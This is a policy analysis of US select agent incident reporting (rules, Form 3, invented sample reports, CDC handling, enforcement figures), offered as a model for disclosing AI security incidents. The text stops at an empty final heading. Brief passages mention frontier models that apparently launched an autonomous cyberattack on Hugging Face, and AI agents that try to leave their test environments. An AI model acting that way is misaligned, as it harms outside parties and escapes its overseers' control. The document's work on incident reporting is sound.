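# Theft, Loss and Release Reporting for Select Agents as a Model for AI Security Incident Disclosure

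## The select agent program and the question it raises for AI

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the United States government lists because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. They include the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox virus, the foot-and-mouth disease virus and ricin, a poison from castor beans. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the laboratories that hold these agents, currently lists 63 and reviews the list at least every two years. The program is run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which covers agents that sicken people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, which covers agents that attack animals and plants. Both agencies cover agents that threaten people as well as livestock, such as the anthrax bacterium.

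An institution that holds select agents must report to the program any theft, loss (it cannot account for some of its stock) or release (a worker is exposed, or the agent escapes its primary containment). The program keeps individual reports confidential and publishes yearly totals. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems have begun to face reporting duties, and the select agent program is one of the few sources of evidence on how a confidential reporting duty works over decades.

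### How the program came about

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Morse (2015), a CDC scientist who co-chaired the committee that the government set up in response, recounts the case in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*. Harris had opened his account by faxing a false letterhead that presented his home as a laboratory. He grew impatient and phoned to ask where his order was, and his description of his planned experiments alarmed the supplier's staff, who called the CDC. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law had forbidden him to buy them, and he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

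Federal rules already restricted dangerous animal and plant pathogens, but a government review found no similar rules for human ones. Congress filled the gap in April 1996 with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which told the Secretary of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The CDC's rule took effect a year later and required anyone who shipped or received a listed agent to register, train staff and keep proper facilities. Morse puts the original list at 42 agents and toxins, while CDC's *The Select Agent Rule* (2002) has 38. The CDC did little active checking in those years, and a later history by the Federal Select Agent Program (2023) describes the early program as "more hands-off" than its successor.

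The 1997 rule covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already held anthrax, and neither sent nor received any, did not have to register. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went through the US mail and caused 22 cases of the disease and five deaths. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, in particular the Ames strain, which investigators had found in all the human cases. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because it left out laboratories that had made no transfers since April 1997. Morse treats this as a loophole in law enforcement. It was just as much a problem for anyone trying to learn how often laboratories had accidents, since nobody knew how many laboratories there were.

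The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain "restricted persons", such as fugitives and people under indictment for serious crimes, from possessing select agents. In June 2002, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act extended the registration requirement from transfers of select agents to their possession and use, and gave the government power to inspect. Part of the same statute, the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002, gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers over animal and plant pathogens.

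In the summer of 2002, the health department mailed forms to facilities across the country, which had until 10 September to declare what they held. Both departments issued interim regulations that December, and the agricultural ones took effect on 11 February 2003, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005). To avoid halting research, the government phased in the requirements and gave laboratories until 12 November 2003 to complete registration. The final rules of March 2005 clarified and added to the interim ones but kept most requirements.

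The anthrax investigation later led to stricter rules for some agents. The Justice Department concluded that the spores had presumably come from a federal laboratory, which shifted attention from outsiders like Harris to people with legitimate access. In 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass harm. These agents, designated "Tier 1" in 2012, include anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. Institutions that hold Tier 1 agents must put three physical barriers around them, install intrusion detection, brief staff every year on insider threats and keep assessing whether the people with access are suitable.

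### Its size at the end of 2024

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities at the end of 2024, according to its annual report. An entity is an institution, such as a university or a state health department, that may run many laboratories under one registration. Academic institutions were 36 percent of the total, state and local government bodies 29 percent, companies 17 percent, federal bodies 13 percent and private non-profits 5 percent. The CDC was the main point of contact for 193 entities and APHIS for the other 37.

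In total, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. Each had passed a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by the FBI that expires after three years. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted persons, and the program denied them access. A little over half of the entities, 119, held Tier 1 agents. Only eight had laboratories at biosafety level 4, the maximum containment level. Program staff conducted 196 inspections that year.

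The program reports no confirmed theft of a select agent from a registered entity since 2003, no deaths among laboratory workers, and no reported illness in the general public from the work. How reassuring this record is depends partly on how fully the entities report incidents.

### What a frontier AI developer has to guard

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. California's legal definition, in the act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The most valuable thing such a company holds is arguably its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. RAND (2024), a research organization that interviewed 32 experts on the subject, explained that a thief who copies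 the weights avoids the enormous amounts of data and computing that training requires. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only modest computing power and a description of its structure, which he might be able to infer from the weights, and he can then use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. By 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, concedes that AI systems are very hard to protect against sophisticated state attackers but thinks the weights in particular are worth protecting. Weights somewhat resemble a vial of plague, since both are small things that could do great harm outside legitimate hands. But a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place,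 so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would a missing vial.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often a kind of event happens per unit of exposure. Suppose a bus company's drivers had 12 collisions last year. The company can't judge much about how safely they drive from that number alone. The rate is 3 collisions per 100,000 miles if the buses covered 400,000 miles, but only 0.3 if they covered 4 million. The count of events is the numerator and the exposure is the denominator. With both, the company can tell whether a bad month is unusual and whether a new training course made a difference.

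According to figures that Morse takes from an earlier analysis of the select agent program's incident reports, laboratories made 3,412 transfers of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed one loss in shipment, or about 3 per 10,000 transfers. The lost agent was a fungus, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it during processing. Because the rate rests on one event, a second loss would have doubled it.

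The choice of numerator also matters. Entities filed 88 reports of loss in those years, but only one was a confirmed loss. For the same exposure, the rate of reported losses is therefore 88 times the rate of confirmed losses.

The choice of denominator can also mislead, though less obviously. The program's registered entities fell from 521 at the end of 2003 to 230 at the end of 2024, while the number of approved people rose from 7,636 to 8,902 over roughly the same period. With a hypothetical 100 incidents in each of the two years, the annual rate per entity would rise from 0.19 to 0.43, which looks like a steep decline in safety, but the rate per thousand approved people would fall from about 13 to about 11. The better measure depends on what causes incidents. If most happen when a person handles an agent, the number of people is a better denominator than the number of entities, and hours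 of handling would be better still.

It's not obvious what the unit should be for AI. A developer-year, meaning one company observed for one year, is easy to count, but it gives a company with a single model and a small staff the same weight as one that runs thousands of automated agents around the clock. Other candidates include the number of people who can access the model weights, the number of models in storage, and the hours that AI agents spend with access to outside systems. A regulator could easily count the companies, but it would need their own records for the other measures.

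### Defensive reporting

Even a well-chosen rate depends on accurate reports, and defensive reporting, meaning reporting shaped by fear of consequences, can distort them. An institution may read its duty to report narrowly, which makes the count too low, or send many trivial reports to avoid a penalty for an omission, which makes the count too high. It may also report late or include little detail.

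A little algebra makes the difficulty plainer. Let N be the number of real incidents in a year, d the share that the institution notices, c the share of those that it reports, and T the number of trivial reports. The regulator then receives

R = N × d × c + T

and sees only R. Take 100 real incidents, of which staff notice 60 and the institution reports half, plus 20 trivial reports. The regulator receives 50. If the institution becomes fully candid the next year and nothing else changes, the regulator receives 80. The published total has risen by 60 percent, and the laboratory is exactly as safe as before. A falling total is no easier to read, because it could come from fewer accidents or from more caution about admitting them.

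People who work with select agents have reasons to be cautious about reporting. The body that receives a report can also suspend the institution's registration or refer the matter to investigators who can seek fines. Morse describes a survey in which 93.4 percent of responding investigators agreed that select agents should be regulated, while many worried that an inadvertent violation would damage their careers. The survey is suggestive at most, because it measured worry and not what people did when something went wrong. Still, this worry probably affects some decisions about what to report, particularly in borderline cases where the rules leave room for judgement.

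### The question for AI

The select agent program raises the question of whether confidential reports from AI developers would be candid, and whether candid reports would be enough to estimate how often security fails.

In the terms above, candour is about c and T. A confidential system removes some reasons to hide an incident, because journalists, customers and competitors do not see the report. The regulator still sees it, though, and may be the reader a company fears most. The company might also worry that the report will not stay confidential. These incentives have begun to operate in California, which already requires frontier developers to report a defined set of serious failures to a state office. From 2027, that office is to send the legislature anonymized summaries.

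Whether candid reports would be enough also depends on N, d and the denominator. An honest developer may not know that someone has copied its weights, or that its own systems have done something outside their permitted bounds. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face announced it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and that OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models had carried it out. The select agent program can also spread its count over a couple of hundred institutions and nearly nine thousand people, whereas few companies train frontier models, and what they do in one year may be a poor guide to the next.

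## What a laboratory must report

Three rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) require laboratories to report the theft, loss or release of a select agent. The rules share the title *Notification of theft, loss, or release* and most of their wording. The Department of Health and Human Services issued 42 CFR 73.19 for agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture issued 9 CFR 121.19 for animal pathogens and 7 CFR 331.19 for plant pathogens.

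### The rule clause by clause

Under clause (a), an individual or entity that discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify the CDC or APHIS by telephone, fax or email. The notice must name the agent and its strain, estimate how much is missing and when it disappeared, give the building and room, and list the law enforcement agencies that the entity has told or intends to tell. This applies even if the entity has since recovered the material or identified whoever took it.

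Only the human rule expressly requires the entity to notify law enforcement directly. The animal and plant rules in the Code of Federal Regulations imply that it will do so by requiring it to list the agencies it notified.

Clause (b) covers occupational exposures and escapes past the primary barriers, meaning the equipment closest to the agent, such as a ventilated safety cabinet. The entity must again notify the CDC or APHIS immediately. It reports the agent, the quantity, the time and duration of the release, where the agent went (into the room, out of the building, into the waste system), how many people may have been exposed, the entity's response and any remaining hazards. Clause (b) does not mention the police. The plant version in the Code of Federal Regulations also omits occupational exposure, presumably because plant diseases rarely affect people.

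Under both clauses the entity must send a completed Form 3 within seven calendar days.

The rules do not specify how many hours "immediately" means. *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, describes it as within 24 hours. According to the review, an entity that is unsure whether anything reportable happened should still send both the notice and the form. Inside the institution, anyone with approved access must tell the Responsible Official at once, and that person or a deputy files the form.

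The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* is inconsistent about when the seven-day deadline starts, counting once from the incident and once from its discovery. Only the second makes sense when a laboratory discovers that a vial has been missing for months, because a deadline counted from the incident would already have passed.

None of the three rules defines theft, loss or release. The definitions come from the program's guidance, including the Federal Select Agent Program's *When to Report* (2018), a set of slides for a workshop of Responsible Officials. A theft is the unauthorized removal of an agent, and a loss is a failure to account for one. Occupational exposure is any "reasonably anticipated" contact with an agent through the skin, eyes or mucous membranes, a puncture, or inhaling an aerosol, that may result from an employee's duties, whether or not anyone falls ill. The phrase "reasonably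 anticipated" lets an entity judge that contact was too unlikely to count.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In January 2024 the health department proposed adding definitions of theft, loss and release to the regulations. The proposal, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), would also have created a Form 6 for "discoveries", in which someone finds a select agent they did not know they had. It would have changed the notification rule only by adding eFSAP, the program's secure online system, as a way to send reports.

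The final rule of December 2024 did none of these things. The CDC finalized the changes to the list of agents and left the rest to a separate regulatory action, and the Department of Agriculture's parallel rule in the Federal Register (2024) dealt only with removals from the list. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) describes further rules on biosafety and security as still under deliberation. The animal and plant notification rules still had their old wording in February 2026, as did the human rule in May 2025. Registered entities already file through eFSAP, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page instructs, although the rules still list only telephone, fax and email.

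Five agents came off the select agent list on 16 January 2025, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mostly infect livestock and give people a feverish illness. The wording of the reporting duty did not change, but it now covers fewer accidents.

### Who must report

The rules bind any "individual or entity", registered or not. Hospital and diagnostic laboratories sometimes find a select agent unexpectedly in a patient's sample. They don't have to register for that if they transfer or destroy the agent, normally within seven days of identifying it, and report the identification on Form 4. If someone is exposed to the agent or it goes missing in the meantime, the laboratory must also submit Form 3 by email, fax or mail.

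These exempt laboratories submitted 339 of the 666 release reports the program received from 2015 to 2017, according to its preliminary count in the 2018 slides. Registered laboratories submitted the other 327. Among registered laboratories, spills caused 25 percent of releases and failures of protective equipment caused 20 percent. Among exempt laboratories, 98 percent of releases were classed as "loss of containment", which is consistent with staff handling a dangerous sample with ordinary precautions because they did not know it was dangerous.

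A laboratory may hold a toxin without registering if the amount is below a threshold. An entity registered for a toxin must report an incident involving any quantity of it, while an unregistered laboratory that spills an amount below the threshold does not have to file a Form 3. Whether a spill appears in the program's figures may therefore depend on whether the laboratory is registered.

### Form 3

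This section describes the fields in APHIS/CDC's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft*, in the edition approved through January 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program's instructions, also titled *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft*, follow the same blocks. The government estimates that a response takes one hour on average.

Section A identifies the institution, the Responsible Official and the principal investigator (the scientist in charge of the work). Section B covers the incident: when and where it happened, when the entity gave its immediate notice, the agent, strain and quantity, the biosafety level, and any connection with a transfer between laboratories or a diagnostic identification. The entity also marks the incident as a release, a loss or a theft, then fills in the section for that type.

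Section B includes a severity rating of negligible, low, moderate or high. The program's instructions for this block are only to enter complete data or tick what applies, with no criteria for the grades. Two careful Responsible Officials could easily grade the same needlestick differently, so a yearly tally by severity would have to be read with caution.

Section C, which covers releases, is the most detailed. The entity ticks a cause (a bite, a spill, a needlestick, failed equipment, work on an open bench and so on) and indicates whether the agent got out of the cabinet, the laboratory or the building. It then reports what protective equipment people wore, how many people, animals or plants may have been exposed, whether infection followed and what medical care the staff received. The last two blocks cover the internal investigation, including any root cause, and the corrective actions.

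Section D covers losses, with options for a recordkeeping error, a sample lost or discarded on site, and a sample lost in transit. The entity gives the names and contact details of the local police officer and FBI agent it notified, the date of the last inventory, and whether and when the material was found. Section E covers thefts, with boxes for forced entry, unauthorized access and help from an insider, and similar fields for law enforcement and recovery.

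Every report also needs an event timeline, a free-text account of what happened and when. For thefts and losses, the form has no blocks for root cause or corrective action, so the entity can explain these only in the timeline. The ticked boxes would be fairly easy to count across hundreds of reports, but someone would have to read the timelines.

The two reports below are invented, including the institution and the people. In the first, a technician pricks her finger while injecting a mouse with *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia.

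| Form 3 block | Invented entry: needlestick |
|---|---|
| Date and time of incident | 3 March 2026, 10:20 |
| Immediate notification | 3 March 2026, by eFSAP |
| Location | Building 4, room 212, safety cabinet 2 |
| Agent, strain, quantity | *Francisella tularensis*, SCHU S4, one syringe (0.1 ml) |
| Type and severity | Release/potential exposure; low |
| Biosafety level | ABSL3 (animal work at level 3) |
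| Type of release | Needle stick/sharps |
| Release outside containment barriers | No |
| Protective equipment | Gloves, gown, powered respirator |
| Potential exposures | Yes: one person, a member of laboratory staff |
| Infection | Not currently known |
| Medical care | Physical evaluation, fever watch, antibiotics; one person |
| Internal investigation | Yes. Root cause: the technician held the mouse by hand and it twisted |
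| Corrective actions | Retraining, updated procedure, new equipment (restraint tubes) |
| Event timeline | 10:20 needlestick. 10:25 technician washes the wound. 10:40 she tells the Responsible Official. 11:10 clinic starts antibiotics. 11:45 Responsible Official notifies the program. 9 March: Form 3 submitted |

The agent left the cabinet only on the needle, so the incident counts as a release only because the technician was exposed. The severity rating is an early guess, because the technician might still fall ill. The laboratory submitted the form on 9 March, one day before the deadline.

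The second invented report concerns a vial of plague bacteria that staff could not find during a routine count.

| Form 3 block | Invented entry: missing vial |
|---|---|
| Date and time of incident | Discovered 14 April 2026, 14:00; time of loss unknown |
| Immediate notification | 14 April 2026, by telephone |
| Location | Building 4, room 118, freezer 3 |
| Agent, strain, quantity | *Yersinia pestis*, CO92, one vial (0.5 ml) |
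| Type and severity | Loss; low |
| Biosafety level | Storage area |
| Type of loss | Inventory/recordkeeping error |
| Local law enforcement notified | Yes, with agency, officer and telephone number |
| FBI notified | Yes, with agent and telephone number |
| Material found | Yes |
| Duration of loss | Recovered 16 April 2026; missing for up to 94 days |
| Last inventory | 12 January 2026 |
| Potential exposure | No |
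| Event timeline | 14 April, 14:00: count finds 11 vials, inventory lists 12. 15:00: second count agrees. 15:30: Responsible Official notifies the program, police and FBI. 16 April: staff find the vial, sealed, in a neighbouring box. 20 April: Form 3 submitted |

The vial was probably never in danger, but the police and the FBI heard about it on the first afternoon. The 94 days are the time since the last count, which is the longest the vial could have been out of place.

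### Hard cases

A discrepancy in a vial count is reportable if staff can't account for it, because the program defines loss as a failure to account for a select agent. If a recount ten minutes later finds all 12 vials, arguably nothing was lost. The rules set no limit on how long staff can search before a missing vial counts as lost, but the inspector general's advice to report when unsure suggests reporting early.

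Such cases made up much of the early record. CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins*, which covers February 2003 to the end of 2006, lists 28 reports of possible loss. Ten came from inventory discrepancies and twelve from transfers that were never shipped in full. The 2024 proposal would have defined loss as being unable to account for an agent "known to be" in the entity's possession. Under that definition, a laboratory arguably would not have had to report a vial that existed only on paper because of a typing error.

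Laboratories would have used the proposed Form 6 to report finding a vial they should not have had. The CDC counted at least 100 cases since 2003 in which people found agents they were not registered to hold, often left behind by departed colleagues or kept under obsolete names. For now, under the Form 3 instructions, entities are to use the timeline to explain any find in an unregistered place.

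According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, the recipient must report a package that has not arrived 48 hours after the expected delivery time, and follow up with Form 3. A van stuck in snow can therefore lead to a loss report, and the package's arrival an hour later does not cancel it. Before 48 hours, the recipient does not have to report a late package under this guidance, though a theft might be under way. HHS OIG recommended that the Food and Drug Administration add the 48-hour notice to its own laboratories' security plans, which lacked it, and the agency agreed.

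A torn outer glove is much harder to classify. High-containment staff often wear two pairs, and if the inner glove is intact, the agent has probably not touched the skin. The current definition depends on whether contact was reasonably anticipated, so an entity could decide either way. The 2018 workshop slides list glove tears during work with a select agent as an example of a breach at biosafety level 2, without distinguishing outer gloves from inner ones. The 2024 proposal would have removed this discretion by counting any failure of protective equipment "in the presence of" an agent as a release.

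COGR, an association of more than 200 research universities and affiliated institutes, objected in its *Response to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) that the proposal treated a breach as an exposure even where a second layer had held. It said employees currently tell biosafety staff about any possible equipment failure, and those staff assess whether anyone was exposed before reporting to the government. If every tear required a federal report, it warned, employees might stop mentioning tears. COGR also noted that agencies often take several months to process a release report, and that many harmless reports might overwhelm them. Its members would have to do the paperwork, so it has an interest in a narrow definition, but its point about employees is plausible because biosafety staff can only assess what people bring to them.

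Counting minor events such as glove tears can greatly raise a laboratory's reported incident rate. The US Army's infectious disease institute recorded incidents in 0.054 percent of entries to its level 4 laboratories in 2010 and 0.261 percent in 2011, almost five times the rate. CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) reports the institute's explanation that it had begun to track pinholes and small tears in outer gloves to find out which gloves performed badly. An AI developer that started to log every blocked attempt by an agent to leave its test environment would probably see a similar jump.

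Two of the program's own scenarios show that reporting depends on whether live agent got past a barrier. In the first, a tube of plague bacteria leaks inside a centrifuge because a safety cup fails. The centrifuge is inside a safety cabinet, and everyone nearby wears a respirator. The program does not require a report, because the bacteria stayed within primary containment. In the second, a researcher in a level 2 laboratory notices odd labels on some samples and learns that the bacteria in them had not been properly killed. The tubes had stayed closed but had been unsecured for three days. The laboratory must report this, because live agent was outside the registered space.

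The last case is a sample that staff identify as *Brucella* only after handling it on an open bench. A hospital technician cultures blood from a feverish patient, and days later the colonies turn out to be one of the three *Brucella* species that were on the select agent list until January 2025. By then several colleagues may have inhaled the bacteria. While those species were listed, the hospital had to report this as soon as it identified the bacteria, and the reporting form has a box for open-bench work. The hospital no longer has to report it, but it must still report the same mistake with *Francisella tularensis*, which remains listed.

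One commenter warned the CDC that *Brucella* caused the work-acquired infections clinical laboratories reported most often, and that hospitals would probably stop reporting exposures if it left the list. The agency replied that the bacteria rarely kill or spread between people, and that doctors readily recognize and treat the disease. Those are reasonable grounds for taking *Brucella* off a list of potential weapons, but the change makes accident totals from before and after 2025 hard to compare, because technicians can still inhale the bacteria and the program will no longer count these exposures.

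### One form for needlesticks and thefts

Laboratories report needlesticks and burglaries on the same form, which some biosafety specialists have long thought a mistake. Joseph Kanabrocki, then assistant dean for biosafety at the University of Chicago, told CIDRAP News in 2013 that he supported separating occupational exposures from theft and loss reporting. He argued that occasional exposures are inevitable and, unlike thefts, are not uncontrolled events. Treating laboratory infections as an occupational health matter could also encourage people to report them.

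The same complaint came up when the inspector general surveyed a small group of registered entities in 2017. One suggestion was to create a separate reporting mechanism for releases, on the grounds that they are probably much more common than thefts and losses, and that grouping all three on one form suggests illegal activity and possible punishment to many entities. The form's wording gives the complaint some support. People who sign release reports certify them under the same printed warning that appears on theft reports, which says that violations of the regulations may bring civil or criminal penalties, including imprisonment.

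The CDC responded only in part. It told the inspector general that reports do not automatically lead to penalties or fines. In October 2017 the White House budget office approved a revised form that clarified what counts as a release or a loss and added fields for the type of exposure. By March 2021 the Federal Select Agent Program had also given the form its present title, which puts "release" first and "theft" last, but it kept a single form for all three.

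Splitting the form would do little for the statistics, because releases, losses and thefts already have their own sections and anyone with access to the reports can count them separately. The argument for splitting it is that people might report more candidly. Neither Kanabrocki nor the surveyed entities had evidence of how many reports the shared form deters, and a new form would still go to the same regulator with the same powers. But a technician might be more willing to mention a pricked finger, and the change would be easy to try. The CDC proposed a separate form in 2024, but it was for discoveries of unregistered agents, and exposures would have stayed on Form 3.

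## What the regulator does with a report

The CDC treats each report as a case that it opens, investigates and closes. HHS OIG charted the steps in its 2018 review, based on 2017 policies. The chart covers only the CDC, the main contact for most registered entities, and APHIS may work differently.

### From the first notice to a closed file

Suppose the CDC receives the report about the technician who pricked her finger while injecting a mouse with the tularemia bacterium. Staff log the first notice and then Form 3. They decide whether a theft, loss or release happened, which one it was, and how much risk it poses to public health. When a doubtful case turns out to be none of these, the CDC sends a letter of "no findings" and closes the file.

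The needlestick is clearly a release. The CDC also grades the danger to workers. HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) lists four grades: minimal or no exposure, potential exposure, possible occupational illness and occupational illness. The technician's case would be a potential exposure, as were nearly all the releases that the CDC graded from 2013 to 2015.

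The hypothetical missing vial, which staff found two days later in a neighbouring box, is harder to classify because the CDC could record it as either an incident or a loss. HHS OIG describes an entity that reported a missing vial and found it shortly afterwards. The CDC recorded this as an "incident", its label for reports that fit none of the three definitions. But the program's nine losses for 2024 include one that the entity recovered after the FBI had heard about it.

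For a theft or loss, the CDC reviews the entity's security and notifies the FBI if appropriate. It also checks that the entity contacted the law enforcement agencies named in its incident response plan. For a release, the CDC notifies other federal agencies if appropriate and checks that the entity contacted the public health agencies named in the plan. CDC staff can enter laboratories at every biosafety level, but they are not first responders.

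The CDC then looks for what contributed to the event, and may visit to collect more information. In the needlestick case, it would presumably start with the root cause given on Form 3, that the technician held the mouse by hand. The CDC sends the entity a signed letter with its findings and the actions that should make a repeat less likely. The entity must reply, and the CDC closes the file once the entity has shown that it has dealt with the problems. Until then, the two keep corresponding, and the CDC may inspect again.

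The regulator's investigation can change how a report is understood. Between 2013 and 2015, an entity reported that it could not find an insect infected with a select agent. The CDC investigated and concluded that staff had probably miscounted and that the insect had not escaped.

The chart gives no deadlines for the CDC's own steps, which is consistent with COGR's complaint that processing is slow.

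### Inspections

Some inspections follow directly from a report. HHS OIG counted 500 CDC inspections of 275 entities from 2013 to 2015. Of these inspections, 25 were "compliance" inspections, prompted by a specific problem such as a reported release or a complaint, and 20 of the 25 were unannounced. Entities filed 341 reports in those years, so even if every compliance inspection followed a report, there was only about one for every 14 reports.

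| Type of inspection | CDC, 2013–2015 | CDC and APHIS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal of a registration | 273 (55%) | 24 (12%) |
| Verification | 130 (26%) | 141 (72%) |
| New space or other amendment | 26 (5%) | 15 (8%) |
| Compliance | 25 (5%) | 2 (1%) |
| Maximum containment | 20 (4%) | 9 (5%) |
| New entity | 10 (2%) | 5 (3%) |
| Reinspection and investigation | 16 (3%) | No such category |
| Total | 500 | 196 |

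Entities renew at least every three years and most were due in 2022, so the low number of renewals for 2024 is not surprising. The count of two compliance inspections may understate how often a report led to a visit that year, because the Federal Select Agent Program counts each inspection only under its main purpose, and one maximum containment inspection was also a compliance inspection.

The Federal Select Agent Program's slides, *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*, list "Form 3" inspections as a separate category. Renewals and verifications made up 840 of the 940 inspections from 2019 to 2023, so at most 100 were Form 3 inspections. The number was probably far lower, because the remaining 100 also include compliance inspections, visits that entities requested, and new registrations. Most reports therefore seem to end in correspondence rather than an inspection.

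Inspectors also check whether entities obey the reporting rule. From 2013 to 2015, CDC inspectors made 8,111 citations, which are findings of possible noncompliance. Biosafety and security accounted for 61 percent of them. Less than half a percent, or at most 40, fell under the rule on reporting thefts, losses and releases. Inspectors made another 43 citations under the security rule over the procedures in security plans for reporting suspicious people, losses and releases.

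The program currently defines a verification inspection as a review of the parts of a registration with the highest risk of compliance problems, often including the entity's response to previous findings. In the online system, a finding stays open until the entity responds adequately. Inspectors can mark it "conditionally closed" if the entity has not fully dealt with it but does not need to do more for now. Of about 3,450 findings from 2019 to 2023, 119 were repeats. Neither the slides nor HHS OIG's chart shows whether inspectors routinely check the changes that the CDC asks for in its letter after a report.

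Neither HHS OIG nor the program describes a rule for using an entity's past reports to decide how often or how closely inspectors examine it. In 2017 the CDC had drafted risk scores to set the timing of inspections, based on an entity's complexity, such as its size and biosafety level. HHS OIG noted that the CDC had no method for combining these scores with other information, including whether the entity had reported events before. The program's 2024 slides still refer to complexity and describe a plan for more remote verification of "low complexity" entities. They also describe using data from the online system to pick likely areas of focus. That system holds Form 3 reports, so inspectors may well read them before a visit, but the slides do not mention this.

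How inspectors treat past reports could affect how openly entities report. CDC officials told HHS OIG that entities with no reports for several years might be riskier than those that reported regularly, and HHS OIG suggested looking at them more closely. A regulator that followed this advice would give entities a reason to report, while one that treated each report as a sign of danger would send more inspectors to the most open entities. A Responsible Official with a borderline case can't tell from the published material which approach applies.

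### Enforcement in 2024 and inspection reports in 2025

The CDC conducted 119 of the 196 inspections in 2024, APHIS conducted 24, and the two conducted 53 together. The program suspended or revoked no registrations. One entity began a corrective action plan, a voluntary set of repairs that the regulator monitors, and another continued a plan begun in 2020. The program referred one entity to APHIS's investigators for breaking the rules on inventory and records, and none to HHS OIG.

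The program also sent 14 matters to the FBI. Nine were losses, most of them explained by record-keeping, and two were agents found outside registered space or not listed in the inventory. The other three involved a trespasser who did not enter registered space, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email. The program notifies the FBI of every reported loss, so a notice does not imply that anyone suspects a crime.

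Enforcement was more frequent a decade earlier. From 2013 to 2015 the CDC took 70 actions against 40 entities: 50 referrals, 16 corrective action plans and four suspensions. The 44 referrals to the FBI and APHIS all concerned either vials that entities had reported missing or problems with the use or storage of agents. The investigators closed all 44 without criminal charges or any other action. An entity that reported a missing vial in those years therefore had some reason to expect a referral but not a penalty.

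In June 2026, the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published its summary of 2025 inspection reports, which inspectors send to an entity after a visit. The summary measures how quickly the reports go out. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review of the program, had recommended publishing such figures every year.

The program issued 164 final reports in 2025, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days. Of the 20 late reports, 19 were due to a 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn. The program had met the target for every report in the previous three years. In 2025 it also issued two "immediate action" findings, which it reserves for serious violations that an entity must address urgently.

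The summary counts inspection reports, not inspections. Seven of the 164 reports covered visits in 2024, and reports on 12 visits from December 2025 were still pending. This suggests about 169 inspections in 2025, down from 196, and the funding lapse probably explains part of the fall. The summary has no figures on sanctions or on how long the agencies take to handle theft, loss and release reports.

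### When a reported event leads to a sanction

The Federal Select Agent Program can take additional action after a serious inspection finding or "in an instance of a theft, loss, or release", according to one of its handouts. In practice, according to HHS OIG, the CDC first works with an entity to bring it into compliance, which may include a warning letter. The program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* describes the stronger measures.

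| Measure | When the program may use it | Effect on the entity |
|---|---|---|
| Increased monitoring | The entity is struggling to comply or keeps repeating violations | Closer follow-up and possibly more visits |
| Corrective action plan | Several violations point to a systemic failure | The entity repairs them on an agreed timetable; if it declines, it has 30 days to fix everything |
| Immediate action | A serious danger that stopping or changing one activity would remove | Work may stop for one agent, one investigator or one area |
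| Suspension | An imminent danger to health or security | All work stops, though the entity may keep its agents in secure storage |
| Revocation | The entity cannot or will not comply and is a threat | The entity loses its registration |

The program refers every full suspension to outside investigators. It may ask HHS OIG or APHIS's investigators to seek civil penalties, and it refers suspected crimes, such as knowingly submitting a false document, to the FBI.

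According to HHS OIG, the CDC posted a statement in September 2017 on when a reported event may lead to one of these actions. This depended on the type and severity of the event and on other factors, such as the laboratory's biosafety level. The statement did not give immunity to entities that report, although the CDC has also said that penalties are not automatic.

The current text of *Severity Spectrum* is more specific. A release that could infect someone is a serious violation if the entity has not identified the root cause or has failed to correct the problem after repeated incidents. Examples of grounds for suspension include a release that does infect someone and one that escapes secondary containment (the laboratory itself) and endangers the public. Copying errors in inventories are a low-severity violation, while records too inaccurate to account for the agents are a serious one.

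For the invented needlestick, the entity's explanation and its new restraint tubes would probably satisfy the regulator. If the technician later fell ill with tularemia, the same accident would be on the list of grounds for suspension. HHS OIG did not mention an infection in its reasons for the four suspensions from 2013 to 2015, even though one release in those years made a worker ill. Still, a Responsible Official who reads the list could conclude that the worst accidents are the riskiest to report.

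*Severity Spectrum* gives no example of a failure to report a theft, loss or release. Its list of examples is not meant to be complete, and HHS OIG confirms that the CDC can act against an entity for failing to report. But the program would strengthen the incentive to report by listing a concealed needlestick next to the penalties for a reported one.

### Checking reports against records

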